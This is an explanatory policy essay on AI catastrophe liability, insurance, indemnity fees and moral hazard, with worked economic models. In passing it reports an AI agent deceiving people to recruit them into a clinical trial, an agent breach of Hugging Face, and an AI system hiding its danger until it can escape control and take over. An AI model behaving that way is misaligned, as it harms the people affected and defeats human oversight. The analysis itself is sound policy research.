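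Resilience can work even if developers pay for it. A backup generator keeps a hospital running whether a taxpayer or an AI company bought it. Kapoor and Narayanan's case for building defences quickly would be just as strong if developers paid part of the cost, as long as the government started without waiting for their money.

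## The case for making AI developers pay for the backstop

If an AI disaster were large enough, the government would respond regardless of what it had said beforehand. Some researchers conclude that it should make this implicit guarantee explicit, charge AI developers for it and attach conditions. Good public defences would then do less to encourage carelessness, because a developer that made an accident more likely would pay more.

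The proposals differ most in when the developer pays. Charging the developer before an accident can cover disasters too large to collect for afterwards, but someone has to estimate the danger in advance. Waiting until afterwards lets a court look at what happened and who was responsible, but by then the developer may be bankrupt.

### A government guarantee with a fee

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed a mandatory government indemnity. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run of a model above a certain size. If the model later caused a disaster, the government would cover the developer's liability.

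To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a panel of experts would estimate how likely they were. The fee would equal the expected damage, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. In the earlier testing example, with a 2 percent chance of a $10 billion accident, the fee would be $200 million. The extra testing would cost $60 million and halve the fee, so the developer would save a net $40 million.

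The fee works even if the developer could never pay $10 billion, because it only has to pay $200 million. It could also work for a catastrophe that left no court to sue in, since the developer pays beforehand. Trout notes that the fee is in effect a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others.

The fee can also include what the government spends on its response. In the version of the example with public defences, the developer skipped the tests because it ignored the $2 billion the government spent on containment. A fee that covered both this spending and the $5 billion of damage would make the tests worth doing.

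All of this assumes that the fee falls when a developer tests more. Trout recommends tying it to effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. That would discourage very large training runs, but two developers that used the same effective compute would pay the same fee even if one had skipped its tests. Trout criticises American nuclear indemnity fees on similar grounds, because they rose only with a plant's power output.

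The fees might fall in later years if experts came to think that models of a given size had become safer, but they would fall for every developer, including those that had done nothing to improve safety. Rewarding careful developers would require a separate fee for each developer, which Trout mentions only briefly. Separate fees matter because a developer with an indemnity owes nothing for the damage it causes. If its fee didn't depend on its testing, the developer would have less financial reason to test than it has under ordinary liability.

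### Getting honest estimates from experts

The developers know more than anyone about their own models, but they want a low fee. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted.

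Suppose the survey asks whether the risk from models of a certain size is high or low. On average, the experts predict that 20 percent of the group will answer "high", but 30 percent do. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. "High" scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41, and "low" scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. In Prelec's method, experts also score points for accurately predicting how others will answer.

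Experts can expect honest answers to score best because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will suspect that some colleagues have seen similar ones. She therefore expects the answer "high" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so she expects it to score best. An expert who thinks the risk is low can reason in the same way about "low".

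The reasoning fails if a panelist expects most of the others to lie. Trout would therefore fill most of the panel with independent experts who have no stake in the fee. For the developers on the panel, he suggests either paying enough for informative answers that lying isn't worth it, or setting each developer's fee without using that developer's answers.

Ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee removes its reason to understate the risk. Developers could still agree to give low estimates and reduce everyone's fees, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' costs. However, a developer might exaggerate the risk to raise those costs, so the payment for honest answers would have to outweigh that temptation too. Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and stop participants from polling the experts just before the survey.

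He says the available studies agree with the theory but that the method needs more testing. Even if it works perfectly, it only gets experts to report what they believe, so if most of them are wrong about the danger, the fee will be wrong too.

Trout would use part of the money for safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their competitors also benefit from it. Under quadratic financing, developers choose which projects to support and the government tops up their contributions. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, so the government adds $12 million. If only one developer contributes and gives $4 million, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing.

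The money therefore goes to research that several developers find useful. The scheme also gives a developer an incentive to split its $4 million among four fake contributors, so the government would have to check contributors' identities. It could also help pay for public resilience. Developers would have a reason to contribute because better defences would reduce the expected damage and therefore their fees.

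### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Trout's later work relies more on private insurers. He recommends a narrow mandate requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes but not against everyday losses such as copyright claims. He wants one specialised insurer to cover all of them, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the firms it insures. The mandate would ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that companies set up to insure themselves. A captive isn't independent enough to stand up to its parent company, and it does nothing to make other developers safer.

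*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) proposes that the government first encourage developers to form a mutual voluntarily. If they don't, the government could require them to buy catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company. Trout expects this would mean higher premiums and a more hostile relationship, and he hopes the threat would persuade developers to form the mutual.

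Suppose five developers of equal size form a mutual, and one of them causes a $10 billion accident. The other four pay $8 billion between them, so they have a strong reason to demand inspections and safety standards. But the developer responsible pays only $2 billion, so the extra testing would have saved it just $20 million on average (1 percent of $2 billion), much less than the $60 million cost. To get members to do the testing, the mutual would have to cut the premium by at least $60 million for those that do it, or make it a condition of cover. A mutual that charged all its members the same premium without inspecting them would make the problem worse.

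Investors could provide some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors pay into a separate company, which keeps their money in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest each year. If a catastrophe defined in the contract occurs, the money goes towards paying for the damage and the investors lose it.

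The interest rate would include a surcharge that depended on an independent score of the developer's safety practices. The proposal's guess is that the average yearly loss would be 2 percent of the money invested. Because this guess is so uncertain, investors would want an extra four to six times the expected loss, for a total of 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million.

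That would cover at most 5 percent of the damage in a $10 billion accident. It would also do little to encourage testing, since even a perfect safety score couldn't save a developer more than the $10 million it pays. The proposal's goal is a market of $3 billion to $5 billion within several years. With $5 billion of bonds at 10 percent interest, each of the five developers would pay $100 million a year, which might be enough for the safety score to influence its behavior.

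The public might also learn something about the danger from the bonds. According to the proposal, if investors refuse to buy them at a plausible price, the risk may be higher than developers have assumed. But investors might also refuse because they don't understand AI, or because a disaster that cost them the money they put into the bonds would probably reduce the value of their AI shares too.

### Making developers pay after an accident

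In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil wants courts to hold AI developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. American law already does this for people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take some reasonable precaution. Weil thinks a developer that had run all the standard tests would probably win such a case, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak and the sensible decision was not to release the model.

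Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because a bankrupt developer can't pay even when the case against it is simple. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit patients honestly and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The court would make the company pay for their injuries and for the risk that a system that deceives people could have done something far worse.

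How well this works depends on how many near misses there are. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage, and a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. If there are a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, courts can cover the whole risk by adding $1 billion to the damages in each case. If there are only ten, courts would have to add $100 billion per case, far more than the developer and its insurers could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal would fail if near misses were this rare. Near misses may well be rare for the systems he worries about most, which would behave well until they had a chance to do serious damage.

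The Hugging Face breach is roughly the kind of case he has in mind, because the harm was small but similar agents might have broken into a hospital. Under his rule, OpenAI could have owed much more than the cost of repairs. Hugging Face did not sue, but it might have if it had stood to win a large award.

Trout doubts that the rule would work even then. He thinks that it might violate the constitutional right to due process and that courts would produce very different estimates of how much worse an accident could have been. A developer might decide that hiring good lawyers was a safer investment than testing its systems well.

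A government could also bill developers for public spending on harm from AI. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) suggests copying a Vermont law that charges fossil fuel companies for part of the damage climate change does in the state. The law, named after the federal Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste, applies to companies responsible for more than about a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions. The state plans to spend the money on repairing damage and preparing for more. In Frazier's version, if AI made cyberattacks more common, the developers of the most widely used models would pay part of the public cost of recovery. He would also charge companies that replaced workers with AI too quickly.

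This proposal comes closest to charging developers for public resilience. Its effect on how careful they are depends on how the government divides the bill. Suppose the same accident causes $5 billion of damage and costs $2 billion to contain. If the government bills the responsible developer for all of the containment, the extra testing is worth its $60 million cost, as it was with Trout's fee. If the government splits the bill equally among five developers, the responsible one pays only $400 million. Testing then saves it $54 million, which is less than the tests cost, so it skips them. Taxpayers get the money back either way, but only billing the responsible developer for the full amount makes the accident less likely.

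In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that any developer that caused a catastrophe pay as much as it could, and that the rest of the industry be required to cover the remainder. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

This does not directly make a judgment-proof developer more careful, but Friedman hopes that its competitors will press it to be. If the developer has $6 billion, its competitors would owe the remaining $4 billion after a $10 billion accident and $44 billion after a $50 billion one. They might agree on outside audits, share safety tools or form a mutual, and Friedman suggests exempting such cooperation from antitrust law. They would also need to see inside one another's laboratories, which companies in a race might resist.

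Friedman considers letting the rest of the industry start paying before the responsible developer runs out of money, because the company might be close to an important safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous competitor. But governments give similar reasons for rescuing firms that are too big to fail, and a developer that expected this treatment would have less to fear from an accident. To limit this problem, Friedman suggests that the money could be a loan the company has to repay. He also points out that moral hazard between developers is better than the current situation, in which victims bear whatever the company can't pay.

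| Proposal | Who pays | When | Measure of risk | Effect on the developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government indemnity | Developers training models above a set size | Before each training run | Expert survey, combined with effective compute | Discourages large training runs; rewards testing only if each developer has its own fee |
| Narrow insurance mandate | The largest developers, ideally through a mutual | Regular premiums | The insurer's assessment of each developer's risk and activity | Rewards testing through lower premiums or conditions of cover |
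| Catastrophe bonds | Developers pay interest; investors pay for the disaster | Every year | Independent score of safety practices | Rewards safer practices, but only slightly while the market is small |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer whose model caused the harm | After a smaller accident | A court's estimate of how much worse it could have been | Makes it expensive to release a model that might cause a catastrophe |
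| Superfund-style levy | Leading developers and large companies that use AI | After the public has spent money | Each company's contribution to the problem | Encourages care if the responsible company pays, but much less if everyone shares the bill |
| Shared residual liability | The rest of the industry | Usually once the responsible developer can't pay | Computing power, model size and revenue | Gives developers a reason to police one another |

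### Pricing a danger with almost no history

Most of these proposals need someone to price the risk, and many insurers are unwilling to try. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. State regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. The specialist insurers that do cover AI usually limit coverage to between $25 million and $50 million per customer. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of coverage, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

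CSIS, a Washington think tank, says generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can insure something. Insurers don't know how large the biggest loss could be or how often losses will happen, and they know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI. CSIS considers the last problem the most important, because an insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones can't charge them different prices.

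Trout replies that every new risk starts without a history. Insurers can at least test an AI model cheaply by trying to make it misbehave, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. He adds that early nuclear insurers estimated the frequency of serious accidents fairly well despite having very little data. Testing is a good way to find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but insurers can learn much less from it about how often someone will try one or how far the damage will spread.

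The premium doesn't have to be exact, however. In the testing example, an accurate premium would fall by $100 million if the developer did the tests. The insurer could underestimate that reduction by up to 40 percent, and the developer would still save enough to cover the tests' $60 million cost. Trout argues that even a very crude premium, based only on a company's size and how widely it used AI, would slow the riskiest activity. That is probably true, but such a premium would reward a developer for doing less rather than for being careful.

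Computer security insurance gives some reason for doubt. CSIS says it took about twenty years to mature, and insurers still lack the means to check whether customers are as secure as they claim. Trout is more hopeful, because insurers have recently begun scanning their customers' systems continuously. Even on his account, the improvement came slowly, and AI is changing much faster.

CSIS wants the government to set up a national database of AI incidents and license independent organisations to verify companies' AI safety. It also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. CSIS mainly worries that businesses won't adopt AI without insurance. A backstop designed to make insurance cheap could easily undercharge developers, so the verification would need to come first.

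### Finding out who caused the harm

A court can make a developer pay only if someone can show that its model was involved. OpenAI came forward after the Hugging Face breach, but an attacker using an AI model has no reason to do the same. Frazier admits it is a "big assumption" that anyone could trace a meaningful share of cyberattacks to advances in AI.

Weil gives an example where even perfect records wouldn't help. Suppose a developer publishes a model that allows its competitors to catch up, and a more advanced company rushes out a new product in response. If the new product causes an accident, the victims can't sue the developer that published the model.

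Fees paid in advance largely avoid the problem, because the government can charge a developer for a dangerous training run without proving that the run caused a particular accident. A catastrophe bond could also avoid it by paying out once total losses from AI across the industry passed a certain level. But a charge that depends less on who caused the harm also rewards developers less for avoiding it. A sensible system might therefore use advance fees for dangers that nobody can trace to a particular developer, and liability for accidents where there is good evidence of who was responsible, like the Hugging Face breach.

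Some developers will escape both. Weil worries that companies will move to countries with weaker laws, and that courts will struggle to collect from a foreign company with no assets in the country where the harm occurred. If foreign or untraceable models cause much of the danger, careful domestic developers shouldn't have to pay for all the defences, and taxpayers will still have to pay for some.

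### Insurers that reduce liability instead of harm

An insurer saves money when its customers have fewer accidents, but also when their victims lose in court. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are therefore sceptical that insurance will make AI safer. Trout quotes them as saying that liability insurers probably won't set prices that encourage companies to reduce AI safety risks.

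Trout agrees that this is a real danger. He writes that after some computer security breaches, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. The lawyers wanted to avoid creating evidence of negligence, but this also made it harder for the company to learn from the breach. Weil's punitive damages could similarly give a developer a strong reason to hide a near miss, since it might owe billions.

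Trout proposes changing the law to make hiding evidence less useful. If developers have to report incidents, they can't easily hide them. If they are strictly liable, evidence of negligence matters much less, and the insurer has more to gain from preventing the accident. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The law would also void contracts that force someone else to pay a developer's liability.

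These changes have to come before an insurance mandate, or at least alongside it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a draft report for California, warns that premiums stop tracking risk if courts don't hold companies liable. An insurer that never expects to pay a claim has no reason to care how dangerous its customer is. Friedman makes the same point about his own proposal. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California has moved in the other direction. In 2024 its governor vetoed a bill focused on liability for AI harms, and a year later signed one that requires companies to report their risks and safeguards but limits financial penalties to $1 million.

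### When paying feels like permission

A charge can also make people feel entitled to do what they are paying for. In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, several Israeli day-care centres fined parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. An AI developer that has paid its fee might similarly feel less responsible for the consequences, and governments might be slower to restrict it.

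The economic reply is that letting developers pay to take risks is fine if the price is right. In the earlier example of a model that brought $300 million in benefits but required $400 million of defences, a developer that had to pay for the defences wouldn't release the model. If the benefits were $500 million, the developer would release it, and society would be better off. Weil uses this argument against the claim that liability would hold back useful AI, since liability would discourage a release only when the expected harm approached the benefits.

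This reply works better for accidents that society can recover from than for the worst catastrophes. Nobody can compensate the victims of human extinction, and a small error in estimating its probability would change the fee enormously. Weil accepts that governments may need to approve models before release if near misses are too rare for liability to work. Trout also says that his fee should not fully replace regulation. A developer could then pay for some risks and be forbidden to take others.

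### What American bills would change

As of early December 2026, Congress had several proposals that would make it easier to hold developers liable, but none had become law. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican released as a discussion draft on December 2. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This provision seems to fit the Hugging Face breach exactly. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, so developers would not be free to cause harm just because they were willing to pay for it. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

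The sponsors also want civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A September draft from Senate negotiators would have overridden state AI laws. It included a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care usually makes a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, so victims would have to prove more than under strict liability.

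Two other proposals rely on lawsuits. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers whose AI agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue and set separate rules for developers and the businesses that use their systems (congress.wiki, 2025). Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how they trained their models (VentureBeat, 2025). The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law.

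In their reported form, these American bills would mostly make developers pay after an accident. None seems to include a risk-priced premium, an industry mutual or a shared fund for damage that a bankrupt developer can't cover. They could therefore make developers more careful about accidents they can afford, while leaving the public to cover the rest of a catastrophe. Even for smaller accidents, the bills' effect would depend largely on whether the government could sue to recover its emergency spending. If the SAFE AI Act's third parties include only the people and companies whose property a model damages, the developer will still have no reason to consider the $2 billion that the government spends on containment.

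## Which losses a developer bears, from accidents to a takeover

Public defences can make a developer less careful only if they reduce a loss that the developer expects to bear. Much of the argument over whether resilience is a guarantee depends on how often they do that. A small model helps to distinguish the cases in which they do. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's finances or the true risk from AI.

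### How much care a developer chooses

Shavell models a firm that weighs the cost of care against the accidents that care would prevent. Let x be what a developer spends on care, in billions of dollars. Let p(x) be the chance of an accident at that level of care, and let B be the developer's own loss if the accident happens, which can be much smaller than the damage to everyone else. The developer chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

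x + p(x)B

Suppose that p(x) = 0.1e^(−x). A developer that spends nothing has a 10 percent chance of an accident, and each $1 billion of care removes about 63 percent of whatever chance remains. One more dollar of care then lowers the developer's expected loss by 0.1e^(−x)B dollars, which is the same as p(x)B. The developer keeps spending while that saving is more than a dollar and stops when it is exactly a dollar. At that point p(x)B = 1, so:

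p(x) = 1/B

A developer with $100 billion to lose therefore accepts a 1 percent chance of an accident, and one with $200 billion to lose accepts 0.5 percent. (If B is below $10 billion, care never pays for itself and the developer spends nothing.)

### Accidents that would bankrupt the developer

A developer with $200 billion in assets might, for example, risk an accident that would do $1,000 billion of damage. Because it can't lose more than it has, it accepts a 0.5 percent chance of the accident, and the expected harm is $5 billion. If it could pay for all the damage, it would accept only a 0.1 percent chance, and the expected harm would be $1 billion. The $4 billion difference in expected harm is due to the judgment-proof problem.

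Now the government builds defences that halve the damage to $500 billion. The developer would still lose all of its $200 billion, so it spends the same amount on care as before. The expected harm falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and there is no moral hazard. Extra harm doesn't matter financially to a company that would be bankrupt anyway, as Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, and neither does a reduction in harm that still leaves it bankrupt.

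A legal cap on liability may matter less than it seems to, because insolvency already limits what a company pays. Trout noted this when proposing a cap in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). In this example, a cap of $200 billion would not change what the developer pays.

If the developer thinks the government will save half of the company's value, it has only $100 billion to lose and accepts a 1 percent chance of an accident. With the defences in place, the expected harm is then 1 percent of $500 billion, which is $5 billion again, so the prospect of a bailout cancels the entire benefit of the defences.

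Defences might stop half of all accidents before any damage occurs, for example by catching a runaway AI agent before it reaches the power grid, rather than halving the damage from every accident. If the developer took the same care, the benefit would be identical. But the developer would keep its $200 billion in half of the cases where its system fails, so its expected loss would halve too. It would then let the chance of a failure rise to 1 percent, and the expected harm would return to $5 billion. For disasters that would bankrupt a developer, limiting the damage is therefore less likely to encourage carelessness than preventing the disaster.

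These results assume strict liability. Shavell found that the negligence rule can give a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. If courts define reasonable care as the amount that minimises the total cost to society, it is $4.6 billion for a $1,000 billion accident. But the developer would rather spend $3 billion on care and risk bankruptcy, because the spending and the risk together cost it about $4 billion on average.

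Once the defences halve the damage, reasonable care costs only $3.9 billion, so the developer meets the standard. The chance of an accident falls from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent, and the expected harm falls to $1 billion. Here public defences make the developer more careful because they make it cheaper to avoid liability. The margin is small, though, and the result depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is and whether the developer took it.

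### Accidents the developer can pay for

Defences have a different effect on smaller accidents. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, and a developer that can pay for all of it accepts a 1 percent chance of the accident. The expected harm is $1 billion. Defences that halve the damage also halve the developer's loss. The developer then accepts a 2 percent chance, and the expected harm is still $1 billion.

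The developer spends about $0.7 billion less on care. As in the earlier testing example, this choice also costs society the least, although the public gets no extra safety.

This complete offset depends on the formula for p(x). Suppose p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), so that additional care loses effectiveness more quickly. The developer then stops spending when (1 + x)² = 0.1B, so the chance of an accident is the square root of 0.1/B. Halving the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion raises that chance from 3.2 percent to 4.5 percent, but expected harm still falls by 29 percent, from about $3.2 billion to $2.2 billion.

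The expected harm instead rises by about 14 percent under a formula in which care works better, p(x) = 0.1e^(−x²). Theory alone isn't enough to determine which formula is closest to the truth. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) modelled what happens if AI developers' inputs become cheaper, and similarly found that the effect on safety depended on whether safety or performance improved faster with more computing power.

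In practice, the same testing often guards against both small and large accidents. Suppose the original formula applies and an accident is equally likely to do $100 billion or $1,000 billion of damage. The developer's average loss if an accident happens is $150 billion, so it accepts a 0.67 percent chance of one, and the expected harm is $3.7 billion. If defences halve the damage in both cases, the developer's average loss falls to $125 billion and it accepts a 0.8 percent chance. The expected harm falls to $2.2 billion, a drop of 40 percent rather than 50. Some of the moral hazard from smaller accidents has also made larger ones more likely.

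Whether a developer can pay depends on the company and the accident. In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion bill. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, while many startups probably couldn't. The startups' finances have changed quickly since then. He concluded that judgment-proofness, meaning a developer's inability to pay the damages it owes, was not the industry's main problem. This surprised him because he had argued the opposite before.

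A much larger accident could bankrupt even the biggest companies. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. If he is right, most of the benefit from defences that limit damage would come in these catastrophes, where the defences have little effect on how careful a developer is.

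### What a fee changes

Suppose the government charges a fee like the one Trout proposed, but only for the expected uncovered harm. This is the chance of an accident, p(x), multiplied by the damage beyond the developer's $200 billion. For a $1,000 billion accident, the fee is p(x) × $800 billion. Because its own $200 billion is also at risk, the developer now acts as if it would bear the whole loss. It cuts the chance of an accident to 0.1 percent and pays a fee of $0.8 billion.

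If defences halve the damage, the uncovered part is $300 billion, and the developer accepts a 0.2 percent chance and pays $0.6 billion. The table compares the four possibilities, excluding the cost of building the defences.

| Policy | Spending on care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences or fee | $3.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Defences only | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
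| Fee only | $4.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Defences and fee | $3.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $4.9 billion |

Without a fee, the defences save society $2.5 billion. With a fee, they save only $0.7 billion, all of it from lower spending on care. Defences that cost $1 billion would therefore be worth building only if there were no fee. Fees and defences are partly substitutes, at least for accidents caused by developers that the government can charge.

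The developer would not choose this arrangement voluntarily. Shavell showed that a firm that cares only about its average costs won't buy liability insurance if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, because part of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. Here, four-fifths of the premium would cover such losses, and full insurance would raise the developer's total costs from about $4 billion to $5.6 billion.

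As with Trout's indemnity, the fee also has to depend on how much care the developer takes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. Suppose the government made the developer buy full cover at a price that ignored its testing. The developer would lose nothing in an accident, so it would spend nothing on care. The chance of an accident would rise to 10 percent and the expected harm to $100 billion, twenty times what it was without insurance. A flat fee that left the developer's own $200 billion at risk would neither weaken nor improve care.

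### A takeover that leaves nobody to sue

Some researchers worry that an AI system could rapidly improve itself, escape its developer's control and seize power before anyone can respond. If it killed everyone, there would be no victims left to compensate and no court to order compensation. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against such a risk.

The comparison with insurance doesn't hold for human extinction or a takeover. In an extinction, the developer's owners and staff die along with everyone else, and no public fund can bear that loss for them. The government also can't bail the developer out of a takeover and can only make one less likely.

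Liability can still do a little to prevent a catastrophe. Weil's proposed damages for near misses would need smaller accidents to happen first, as he acknowledges in a post for LawAI. Tan (2025) is more hopeful in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A developer about to release a system can't be sure whether a failure would be survivable or fatal to everyone, and the same flaw could cause either. The prospect of paying for a survivable failure could therefore make a fatal one less likely. Liability would help less if a system behaved well until it was able to take over.

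The main deterrent left is the developer's own survival. Suppose the people in charge would give up $200 billion to avoid a takeover that threatened their lives and their company. In the model, they accept a 1 in 200 chance of a takeover. A developer that bore a loss of $1 quadrillion, which is less than ten years of the world's economic output, would accept only a 1 in a million chance. Even people who very much want to live may therefore take far more risk than everyone else would want.

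Public defences can weaken this deterrent. If they stop half of all takeover attempts and the developer knows it, the developer lets the chance of an attempt double to 1 percent, so the chance of a takeover stays at 0.5 percent. With the formula that gave a 29 percent reduction earlier, the chance of a takeover would instead fall by 29 percent.

If the developer believes that useless defences will stop half of all attempts, it takes the same extra risk and the chance of a takeover rises to 1 percent. If the defences work but the developer doesn't count on them, the chance falls to 0.25 percent. If defences stop a share s of attempts and the developer believes they stop a share b, the defences multiply the chance of a takeover by (1 − s)/(1 − b), so the chance rises whenever the developer overestimates them.

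Such mistakes are quite likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Its examples include screening of synthetic DNA orders, plans for responding to cyberattacks and media literacy programmes. These could be valuable against criminals or ordinary failures, but it is hard to know how they would perform against an AI system trying to defeat them. A government that builds such defences should be frank about what they can't do.

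### Overconfidence and the winner's curse

The less a developer believes in the danger of a takeover, the less that danger deters it. In the model, a company that thinks the danger is a tenth of its true size accepts ten times the risk it means to. It would accept a 5 percent chance of a takeover while believing the chance was 0.5 percent.

Trout suspects that the fastest company will also be the one that most underestimates the danger. This is a version of the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Imagine five developers whose estimates of the danger are a quarter, a half, one, two and four times the truth, so that the middle estimate is right. The developer with the lowest estimate spends the least on care, so it may well finish first, and it accepts four times the risk it intended. Companies can correct such errors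 when accidents are frequent, but they would not have a series of takeovers to learn from.

The problem remains even when developers mean well, because any one of them can take a harmful step by mistake, which Trout also describes as the unilateralist's curse. If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is 23 percent.

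Trout doubts that the people who run these companies weigh losses the way the model assumes. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. If he is right, public defences would also change their behaviour less than the model predicts.

### When developers race each other

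A developer that fears an AI takeover may still hurry because it expects a competitor to build the same system anyway. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy a very powerful AI. The winner takes the whole prize, but both suffer if the system turns out to be dangerous.

Suppose the prize is worth $200 billion, deployment costs $50 billion, and there is an even chance of a catastrophe that costs each player $1,000 billion. Deploying first is worth −$450 billion on average (half of $200 billion, minus half of $1,000 billion, minus $50 billion). Letting the other player deploy is worth −$500 billion, so deploying first is better by $50 billion. If the catastrophe costs each player only $500 billion, the two figures become −$200 billion and −$250 billion. The difference is still $50 billion, because a player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whoever deploys.

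Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe would not deter the players. Defences that limited the damage would therefore not encourage them, and so would create no moral hazard in this race. The result relies on the strong assumption that a player who waits does nothing to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

Tan also considers a player who thinks its rival is less careful. If it gives its own system a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 percent, the risk of a $1,000 billion catastrophe adds $100 billion to the value of going first. Defences that halved the damage would cut this to $50 billion. For a developer that races because it distrusts its competitors, resilience could therefore be a reason to slow down.

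Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a different result because their two firms can see and respond to each other's progress. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which represents factors such as alignment research or the preparedness of institutions. The firms can keep to a safe pace without any government telling them to if the risk beyond that threshold is high enough, but they race if it is low.

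Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race and 5 percent if they move at the safe pace. When racing carries a constant 6 percent risk of disaster a year, both firms do better at the safe pace, although they may still race if each expects the other to. Defences that halve the risk to 3 percent make racing more profitable than the safe pace. The firms then switch to racing, and their risk of disaster rises from zero to 3 percent a year.

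But better preparedness can also raise the safe pace. If society could safely absorb new AI fast enough for profits to grow by 8 percent, racing would add only 2 percentage points of growth, and the safe pace would again be the better choice, even with a 3 percent risk. In this model, defences that help society keep up with AI encourage restraint, but defences that only make a disaster less likely can weaken it.

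*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition could matter in a scenario with three developers. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each can use for research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. A racing developer demands about eleven times as large a reduction in danger to accept a month's delay as it would without the contest for first place. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest to match an assumed racing speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that competition is that strong.

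*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development and varied how much private risk they faced. Falling behind drove unsafe choices. The participants were not risking their lives or a company, but if real developers behave the same way, how careful they are may depend more on a competitor's latest model than on the state of public defences.

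### What researchers would have to measure

Five quantities would go a long way towards settling whether resilience makes developers careless:

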